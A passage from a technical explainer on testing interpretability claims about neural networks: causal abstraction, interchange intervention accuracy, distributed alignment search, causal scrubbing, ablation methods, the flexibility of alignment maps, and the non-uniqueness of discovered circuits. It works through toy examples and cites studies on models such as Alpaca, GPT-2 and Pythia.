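Even when a variable can be read from the neurons, the network may not use it. In the three-neuron network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, the first two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), show which number is larger. *Causal Abstraction* presents the rule "if x₁ ≥ x₂, return x₁; otherwise return x₂" as an abstraction of this network, but a swap shows that the rule does not meet the definition. The neurons are 0, 2 and 8 on the base (3, 5), and 2, 0 and 6 on the source (4, 2). Copying the first two source values into the base gives 2, 0 and 8, and the network still returns half their sum, which is 5. The matching change to the rule, setting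 "x₁ ≥ x₂" to true, makes it return 3. The first two neurons affect the output only through the distance between the numbers, so an algorithm that used this distance in the same way would pass the test.

### Scoring partial matches

Causal abstraction either holds or fails, but trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly. The usual graded measure is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and algorithm give the same output. For n tested pairs of base b and source s,

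IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) with the same output after the swap) / n.

If the source and base are the same input, the swap puts back the value that was already there, so IIA on these pairs is ordinary output agreement.

P and Q show how far apart the two scores can be. There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. P and Q agree on all 16 pairs where the base and source are the same input. If we pair their first variables and test all 256 swaps, they agree on 128, or 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. They agree when b = c has the same truth value in the source as in the base, which is true for half the pairs.

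P and Q also agree on every swap if we test only the eight inputs where b = c, because comparing a with b is then the same as comparing a with c. A score of 100% is therefore evidence that the network and algorithm match for the alignment map, interventions and inputs we tested, but they might not match if any of these changed.

IIA is also weaker than causal abstraction because it compares only outputs, whereas the formula compares every mapped value. Suppose a surrogate includes a step that affects nothing, and a researcher pairs it with a neuron the network never uses. No swap changes either output, so the step passes the test no matter what it is supposed to compute.

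### Finding the map in a trained network

The P network keeps each variable in its own pair of neurons because people built it that way. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons and store several variables in the same neurons. The first researchers to use interchange interventions had to guess where a variable was stored. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess could make them miss structure that was there.

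A small example from *Causal Abstraction* shows the problem. A model returns 1 if two bits, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two inner variables hold the bits rotated by 20°:

- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output step reverses the rotation and checks whether the bits add up to 2. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), moving x₁ from the source to the base should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. If we move y₁ instead, the inner values become (0.94, 0.94), the recovered bits add up to about 1.77, and the output is 0. The swap works if we rotate both pairs of values back, copy the source's first coordinate into the base, and rotate the result forward again.

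*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from 2023, learns such a rotation by gradient descent. It trains a matrix R as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a place in the network, and a base and source input.
2. Swap the variable in the algorithm and record the resulting output as the target.
3. Multiply the network's activation vectors for both inputs by R, replace k coordinates of the base's vector with the source's, reverse the rotation, and run the rest of the network.
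4. Adjust R to bring the network's output closer to the target, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues describe an application to a network trained on the task that P models. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched P's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the network's activation space.

Choosing the number of coordinates, k, is also difficult, since an activation vector may have thousands. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns k along with R. They used it on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. The task was to output "yes" if an amount of money lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca was correct 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The table shows each algorithm's highest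 IIA across the layers and text positions they tested.

| Algorithm | Variable or variables swapped | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
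| Bracket identity | The two bounds, as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the first two algorithms describe Alpaca accurately and the last two do not. The first two can both be accurate because "left boundary" is the other algorithm with the second check moved into the final step. Their scores are slightly above Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which can happen when a swap corrects an error. The evidence against the rejected algorithms is a matter of degree, since their scores were roughly 40% to 50% of the way from a random-rotation baseline to Alpaca's accuracy.

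A search over 16.8 million numbers in R might also create a match that the network does not contain. To check this, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a model of the same size with random weights. Some matches scored as high as 69%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%, and the matches disappeared when the researchers changed the prompts. Alpaca's matches persisted when the prompts changed. A rotation learned with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94% on those bounds and 95% on bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Another rotation still scored 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

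According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score is harder to interpret because the researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm, or the network may store its variables in a way that no rotation can separate. More flexible maps can find such variables, but they also make it easier to find matches that mean little.

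### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis about a network by changing everything that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, then checking whether the network still performs well. An interchange intervention instead changes a variable and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's does.

The hypothesis is a simple graph of steps and a list of the network components that carry them out. The procedure works back from the output, replacing each listed component's activation with its activation on a random input that has the same value at the matching step. It replaces the activations of unlisted components with those from any random input. A single run can mix activations from dozens of inputs.

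Under the hypothesis that the P network computes P, we may replace the values of its first pair of neurons with their values on any input that has the same answer to (a = b). These replacements never change the network's answer. Under the hypothesis that the same neurons carry Q's variables, we may instead use their values on any input that has the same answer to (a = c). For the base input 0 0 0 0, one such input is 0 1 0 0, on which the first pair is (0, 1). Using these values changes the network's answer from 1 to 0. Across all the replacements permitted under this second hypothesis, the network's answer stays the same only half the time.

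Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the simpler graph and uses it only to select replacements. This therefore favors vague hypotheses. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters, the procedure allows no replacement that could change anything, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that the network checks whether the counts of opening and closing parentheses are equal, whether the string starts correctly, and whether the nesting ever becomes invalid. Each version of the hypothesis was scored on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. Two versions that specified how only some of these checks worked scored 88% and 84%, while a version that specified all of them scored 72%. The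 most detailed version allowed the most replacements, so its lower score does not make it the worst explanation.

A second experiment examined induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". A simple account of how they work in a two-layer model recovered 35% of the performance. A more complicated account, in which the heads compare three consecutive tokens and information takes additional routes, recovered 86%. Members of the team later wrote that such negative results had led them to give up interpretability research, and that they had become less sure how to interpret the scores.

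### Replacement values and metrics

Researchers often test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its information without specifying what the component represents. They may set its activation to zero, set it to its average, or *resample* it by using its activation on a random input. Redwood Research argues for resampling because the other two methods can put the network in states it never normally enters.

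The P network shows how much the choice can matter. The table gives its share of correct answers after we ablate its first pair of neurons, which register whether a = b, using averages and random values from all 16 inputs.

| Replacement | Inputs where a = b | Inputs where a ≠ b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 100% |
| Random input | 50% | 50% |

Setting the neurons to zero makes the network act as if a and b were always equal. Setting each neuron to its average, 0.25, produces a combination that never occurs on four-bit inputs, and the later layers happen to treat it as if a and b always differed. Someone who tested only inputs where a = b would conclude from zeroing that the neurons were irrelevant and from averaging that every correct answer depended on them.

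The metric can also change the conclusion. After we set the neurons to zero, the network answers 1 on eight of the 16 inputs, the same number as before, so a comparison of average answers would show no effect, even though half the individual answers are now wrong. A comparison of raw outputs would show little effect, because the outputs for the two answers differ by only 0.01.

The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* defines approximate abstraction so that researchers have to specify how they measure the similarity of two results, how often they try each intervention, and how they combine the scores. An average may be enough for some purposes, but a safety test may require a perfect match on certain inputs. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an unsigned guide to interpretability tests, warns that patching scores depend on the prompts and the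 ablation method, and cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues on the effect of the ablation method.

### When the simpler model is a trained surrogate

The same test works when the simpler model is a trained surrogate, with two differences. The surrogate's internal states have no documented meanings, so researchers must choose which of them to match with the network's states. The surrogate also makes its own errors, so after a swap, researchers should compare its output with the network's output, not with the correct answer.

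Researchers can then report the surrogate's fidelity, measured on swaps with the same base and source, and its IIA, measured on swaps with different inputs. If Q were a surrogate for the P network, its fidelity on four-bit inputs would be 100% and its IIA 50%. If both scores were low, the surrogate's ordinary errors might explain the failed swaps. A large gap between the two scores is better evidence that the models use different steps, or that the researchers have matched the wrong states.

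For a decision tree like TREPAN's, the intermediate values are the results of its tests. Changing one result sends the input down the other branch, and the matching change in the network should have the same effect on its output.

Surrogates that replace a single layer are easier to align because they read and write the same vectors as the original layer. But swapping those vectors is a weak test. Suppose a transcoder reproduces its layer's output exactly on every input. After any swap of whole layer outputs, the rest of the network receives the same vector from either one, so the IIA is 100% regardless of how the transcoder computes that vector. To test the steps inside the transcoder, researchers have to match its features with states inside the original layer and swap those.

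## How much freedom the mapping may have

Interchange interventions are evidence about a network's mechanism only if the alignment map identifies a variable that the network already uses. But researchers usually train the map to make these interventions succeed, so a flexible enough map might produce a match even if the network doesn't use that variable.

### Linear maps and dormant pathways

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as the rotations that distributed alignment search learns. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced that method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same kind of map.

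Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even linear maps can mislead. Their example is a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden neurons take the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

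Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We rotate the first two coordinates by 45° and swap the one that records h₁ + h₂. The sum becomes 5, as in the source, while h₁ − h₂ stays at 1, as in the base. The hidden values are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It looks as if the swap changed the network's variable, even though h₃ is still 1. The swap took information about the source from the disconnected neuron, h₁, and changed the output through the dormant one, h₂.

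Language models have room for many such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its hidden activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the name task. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, and should supply the missing name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, to carry the position signal. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's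 preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

| What the swap replaced | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

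The learned direction in the MLP had a large effect on the model's preference, but replacing the whole MLP activation did not. Removing the disconnected part also eliminated most of the effect, though that part should not matter if the model normally uses the direction to produce its output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this last test also rejects good directions. They applied it to h₃ in the small network. Without its disconnected part, the direction for h₃ becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

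That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the swap gives 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. They also interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right. A fall of about 50% in the preference for the correct name can be a tiny change in its probability, such as from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often contribute to the same task, and three that each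 cut the preference by about 50% could together change the answer.

The two groups agree on where the signal is. Wu and colleagues' own search gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, but 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether to call the MLP result an illusion. Makelov and colleagues accept that it could also be described as two copies of the variable that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs. Under either description, the MLP does not normally pass the signal on, so a surrogate that included the MLP as a step would be unfaithful.

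### Any algorithm and any network

Causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues considered what happens if it can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that a map then exists under which every interchange intervention succeeds, for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be listed one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
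2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Transformers with random starting weights almost surely have this property if we ignore rounding.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations makes each possible output the clear winner. Language models can violate this in theory but seem to satisfy it in practice.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
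5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The hand-built network for P violates the second assumption, so no map could recover Q's variable (a = c) from the network's first layer.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a network that does the same four-bit task but has a layer with a different activation vector for each of the 16 inputs. Each input can be read as a binary number from 0 to 15. The map stores this number twice, once in a coordinate that stands for the algorithm's first variable and once in a spare coordinate. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so either one is enough to calculate the value of any variable.

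If the base is 0 0 0 0 (number 0) and the source is 1 0 1 0 (number 10), swapping the first coordinate gives the pair (10, 0). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation vector the map turns it into. After this swap P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1, so we choose a vector that makes the network output 0 to match P, or 1 to match Q. The third assumption guarantees that suitable vectors exist, and because networks are continuous there are infinitely many, so no two pairs have to share one.

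Of the 256 possible pairs, 16 occur normally. If we assign the other 240 in this way, the network scores 100% for P under one map and 100% for Q under another. The map performs the comparisons that distinguish P from Q. The full proof uses real numbers as labels and works through the network one layer at a time, so it also covers combinations of swaps.

### What trained maps can do

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The identity map assigns individual neurons to each variable, the linear map rotates the activations first, and the non-linear map is a reversible neural network.

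Sutter and colleagues' first task was a version of the one P solves, with a list of four numbers in place of each bit. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. They tested an algorithm that computes both equalities and another that computes only the left one before finding the answer. The identity map generally did worst. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps it fell sharply in the third layer, which by itself might suggest that the variables are no longer there.

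A third algorithm copies the first input and does all the comparisons at the end. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists under its assumptions. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations, so they concluded that their map was too small to learn the complicated function described in the proof. An algorithm may therefore fail the test in practice even with a powerful map, but the failure may be due to the map's size.

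Untrained networks violate the fifth assumption but could still be aligned. With the most complex map, the best of five runs reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

The same happened with the name task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million weights, which never learn the task.

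The untrained models would have failed an ordinary comparison of outputs. So when a network's IIA is well above its ordinary agreement with the algorithm, the map may be solving the task.

The clearest experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to decide whether

(A and B) or (B and C)

is true, where A, B and C each say whether two lists of numbers are equal. An equivalent formula is B and (A or C), which has different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, storing the intermediate values in chosen neurons of the second layer.

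| Map | IIA for the algorithm the network was trained to use | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or linear | About 100% | About 75% for the first network, 65% for the second |
| Non-linear | About 100% | About 100% |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm and the non-linear map did not. But training had put the variables in particular neurons, which suits simple maps, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether ordinary training does the same.

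Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it depends on knowing every activation in advance. The trained maps were less extreme, because they worked on inputs outside the training set. In the name task, however, these new sentences used names from the training set. When the test used entirely new names, Sutter and colleagues could no longer align the untrained 410-million-weight model. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

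### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Philosophers had raised a similar problem about when a physical system carries out a computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, early answers required only a mapping under which changes in the system's states match the steps of the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this requirement is too easy to satisfy. For example, if a program goes through the states A, B, A and a rock warms through three temperatures, we can label the first and third temperatures "A" and the second "B". Under that labeling, the rock has gone through the program's states.

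David Chalmers answered that a computation's state usually has several components. To implement the computation, a system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect each other as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because nothing in it corresponds to changing one component and leaving the others alone.

Causal abstraction has similar requirements, since it uses separate variables and tests what happens when one of them changes. Geiger and colleagues therefore see Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument. The map in the proof gives each variable its own coordinate, but these coordinates need not correspond to separate parts of the network in any ordinary sense, because each one can depend on every neuron in the layer.

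Geiger and colleagues accept the result. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if any reversible map, however complicated, makes the interventions match. Such a map gives researchers full control in principle, because it specifies how to produce the effect of changing any variable. They compare the theorem to the proofs that capable agents contain world models. Those proofs also establish internal structure from behavior without restricting how the agent stores it.

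They deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Their example is the algorithm that stores (a = b) without using it and computes the answer to the four-bit task separately. P's other variable, (c = d), can be recovered by checking whether the stored value equals the answer, so a map to P exists. But to set P's (a = b) to 1, we must set the stored value to 1 and also replace the step that computes the answer with one that checks only whether c = d. This replacement rewrites part of the algorithm, so it is hard to accept P as an account of how the original reached its answers.

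Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. A map constructed case by case gives no reason to expect the match to continue. "Implementation" is therefore a weak notion, and mechanistic faithfulness must mean more. Geiger and colleagues do not propose a single class of acceptable maps, and suggest that the right class may differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

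### What each restriction assumes

Several restrictions would block the map in the proof, but each depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

The strictest mapping is the identity map, which uses individual neurons and so assumes that a network keeps different variables in different neurons. According to Sutter and colleagues, most of the evidence for this is indirect, such as extreme activations in particular neurons. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy showed that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. But many neurons have several roles, and even a neuron with one role may carry a variable only jointly with many others. The identity map can therefore miss a variable that the network uses.

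Using a linear map assumes that each variable occupies its own set of directions in the activation space. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects behavior has been shown to be stored non-linearly. But some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, a structure that a linear map would miss. In the name task, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favored linear storage but could not give a formal reason why.

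Researchers could instead allow non-linear maps and penalize complexity. This assumes that a network keeps the information it uses in a form that is simple to extract. The question of how much complexity to allow also arose over probes, small models trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A complex probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, or measuring how long a description the probe needs, but never agreed on a limit. Sutter and colleagues call the corresponding problem for alignment maps the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect that the network stores information linearly, and otherwise examining the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

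Another safeguard is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, as the Alpaca study did. This assumes that training creates the algorithm, so any match in an untrained network must come from the map. This control would have exposed the non-linear maps in the name task. However, it measures only what the map can do alone and does not show which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

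Testing on held-out inputs shows whether the map works beyond the inputs it was fitted to. It can expose memorization, as when Makelov and colleagues, in a separate experiment, trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction might show only that the model can be made to return the source's answer. The test assumes that the network stores a variable in the same way for old and new inputs, and its strength depends on how much the new inputs differ from the old ones. Testing on new names distinguished the trained Pythia model from the untrained one. In the experiment with two logical formulas, the test inputs were new but came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the non-linear map still matched both algorithms.

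## Whether only one mechanism passes the tests

Several explanations of one network might pass the same tests, even when alignment maps are kept simple enough to stop researchers from matching almost any algorithm to almost any network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation.

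### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation consists of an algorithm, here a series of logic gates such as AND and OR, and the neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers can look for one in either of two orders:

- *Circuit first.* They find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces the behavior, and then work out what each part of it computes. Méloux and colleagues called a circuit perfect if it still gave every correct answer after they deleted the rest of the network. They then listed every way of assigning gates to its neurons that fits their activations.
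- *Algorithm first.* They propose an algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables. Méloux and colleagues called a mapping perfect if every interchange intervention succeeded.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both had perfect mappings, 159 in total, even after leaving out mappings that others already covered.

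As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

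When a network of fixed size learned more logic gates at once, the number of explanations per network fell as the number of gates rose to about four. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks with the same weights but are also vastly larger, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations to expect for a language model.

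Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its 128-neuron layers were too large to search, but the last layers, in which nine neurons lead to one output, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these forms a perfect circuit for the whole network when joined to all the earlier layers. The ambiguity they found is therefore in a part of the network about as small as the XOR example.

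### Different descriptions and real conflicts

Two explanations of a network can differ without contradicting each other, for instance when one is more detailed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, at the finest level of detail, a circuit is an explanation of itself.

Méloux and colleagues looked for only one kind of explanation, but they still counted some explanations separately when the differences were harmless. They give full results for another XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed the swap tests, with 12 mappings in total. Two of the formulas, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which activations they label 0 and 1. The other two formulas add a step.

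In all 12 mappings, the second neuron of the first layer registers whether both bits are 1. Another neuron in that layer registers whether at least one bit is 1, but this is the first neuron in some mappings and the third in others. A surrogate with these two steps would fit every mapping, as long as it did not specify where the network carries out the second step.

The circuit-first search produced 114,230 readings of the same network, and some of them conflict. In one circuit, the activations of the first two neurons both fall as the number of ones in the input rises from zero to two. Each neuron has three levels, but a logic gate has only two values, so every reading must merge two of the levels. In half of this circuit's 24 readings, the first neuron is "not both" and the second is "neither", and in the other half they are swapped.

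Both versions fit the activations on every input, but they predict different results for interventions. Suppose the base is 0 0 and the source is 0 1, and we copy only the first neuron's activation.

| Reading | First neuron after the swap | Second neuron | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is "not both", second is "neither" | 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 0 |
| First is "neither", second is "not both" | 0 (was 1) | 1 | 1 |

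At most one of the two predictions can be right. The circuit-first search never makes this swap, so it accepts both readings. The other search does use swaps, and all 12 of its mappings place "both" or "not both" in the second neuron, as the second reading does. Many of the 114,230 readings may have survived only because the circuit-first search did not test them with interventions.

Redundant parts also produce multiple circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If we delete either node, the other still gives the right output, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, though neither describes the whole mechanism.

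Interventions distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it does not contain A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} predicts both results.

### Interchangeable parts in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar ambiguity in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar, but the models answered "Simba" when the activations of 12 chosen neurons were replaced with their activations on a question about who the main character is. Replacing the activations of random neurons did not have this effect.

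Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, subsets of four to eight neurons were enough to reverse the model's preference, depending on the model. Across all questions and models, all 12 neurons together reversed the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This was more common when the model's preference for the correct answer was slight (13 of 15 cases) than when it was stronger (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

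These subsets show that there are several ways to change an answer, which is weaker than showing that the network has several ways to produce it. When a model is nearly undecided, small changes in many different places can each be enough to change its answer.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that very different circuits can be partial views of the same computation. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. To find circuits, they used ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output. They ran it three times on fresh data for each model and condition, which gave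 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band shared 38%, so nearly all the variation came from the search rather than the words.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. This improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as it did on that one. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly. The connections common to all conditions included most of the induction heads and the earlier heads that supply them, which together form the known copying mechanism.

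They attribute this to redundancy. In the network with two copies of X, a method that removes one part at a time can delete either A or B, but must then keep the other. Slight differences in the data can determine which one it deletes.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six networks, they confirmed that the rules used different parts by disabling different groups of components. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

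The case for a single mechanism is weaker where it relies on interchange interventions. In the four larger models, swapping internal states between word bands succeeded at least 94% of the time. But these swaps replaced the whole activation vector at the final position, in a late layer (layer 21 of 24 in the largest model). By then the vector may already contain the answer, so a swap could succeed whichever mechanism produced it. Makou and colleagues also leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways or whether the search finds different minimal subsets of a single pathway.

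*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 Small on the name task. Mahale varied seven choices a researcher has to make, such as the discovery method, the replacement values and the metric, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Pairs agreed 60% of the time on whether an example was answered correctly, about what chance would produce given each circuit's accuracy. The circuits also supported opposite conclusions, with 48% pointing mainly to the early layers and 44% to the late ones.

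Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. However, their accuracy ranged from about 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones, and a circuit that fails on half the examples is a poor explanation. Accuracy does not fully explain the differences between circuits, since even the accurate ones made errors on different examples. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the data, while Mahale changed the method, so both results can be correct.

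### Networks with a planted mechanism

Nobody knows the true mechanism of most trained networks, so researchers cannot check which circuit is right. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by using small transformers built to implement a known mechanism.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these networks and four language-model tasks with published circuits. They made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some of each circuit's parts for others. They then scored every circuit in the usual way, by replacing the signals outside it and comparing its output probabilities with the full network's. Separately, they measured how often each circuit gave the full network's answer on new prompts.

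The planted circuits gave the network's answer at least 97% of the time, but the usual score did not always rank them above the circuits they were compared with. The table shows how often, in pairs that included a planted circuit, the score ranked the circuit with worse answers higher.

| Replacement for outside signals | Wrong preferences, across the ten networks |
|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 0% to 9.3% |
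| Zeros | 0% to 77.2% |

Some of the errors were large. In one network, when the replacements were zeros, the wrongly preferred circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the better ones. Geng and colleagues found the same problem in the four language-model tasks, where they compared circuits found by automated methods. The worse circuit got the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. A better search would not fix this, because the right circuit could still be rejected on its score after the search had found it.

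Geng and colleagues blame the replacements, which change the inputs to the parts that remain. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the preference in 96 of 100 selected cases. Their own standard is still a comparison of outputs, so a circuit could do well on it without matching the planted mechanism.

It is also unclear how closely planted networks resemble ordinary ones. *MIB* describes InterpBench's circuits as hand-crafted and its tasks as relatively simple. When Geng and colleagues used activations from other prompts as replacements, the score was wrong about 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of rival circuits in the planted networks and 4.4% to 7.8% in the language models. The ranges overlap, but this indirect comparison shows only that the score's error rates are similar on both kinds of network. A network designed around one mechanism may have few of the redundant pathways that make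 ordinary networks ambiguous, which would make its circuit unusually easy to recover.

Training a network on a chosen task does not guarantee that it learns the chosen mechanism either. Makou and colleagues trained ten networks on their two rules, but only seven learned both, and one of those seven failed the check for separate parts. They caution that their method may not detect competing mechanisms in a language model, even if it detects the difference in networks like these.

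*MIB* covers a wider range of tasks and models, but good results on one benchmark may not carry over. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, has the best average score on *MIB*. On their copying task, however, EAP-IG circuits were 2% to 15% accurate in the four larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size were 88% to 96% accurate.

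### Whether an explanation has to be unique

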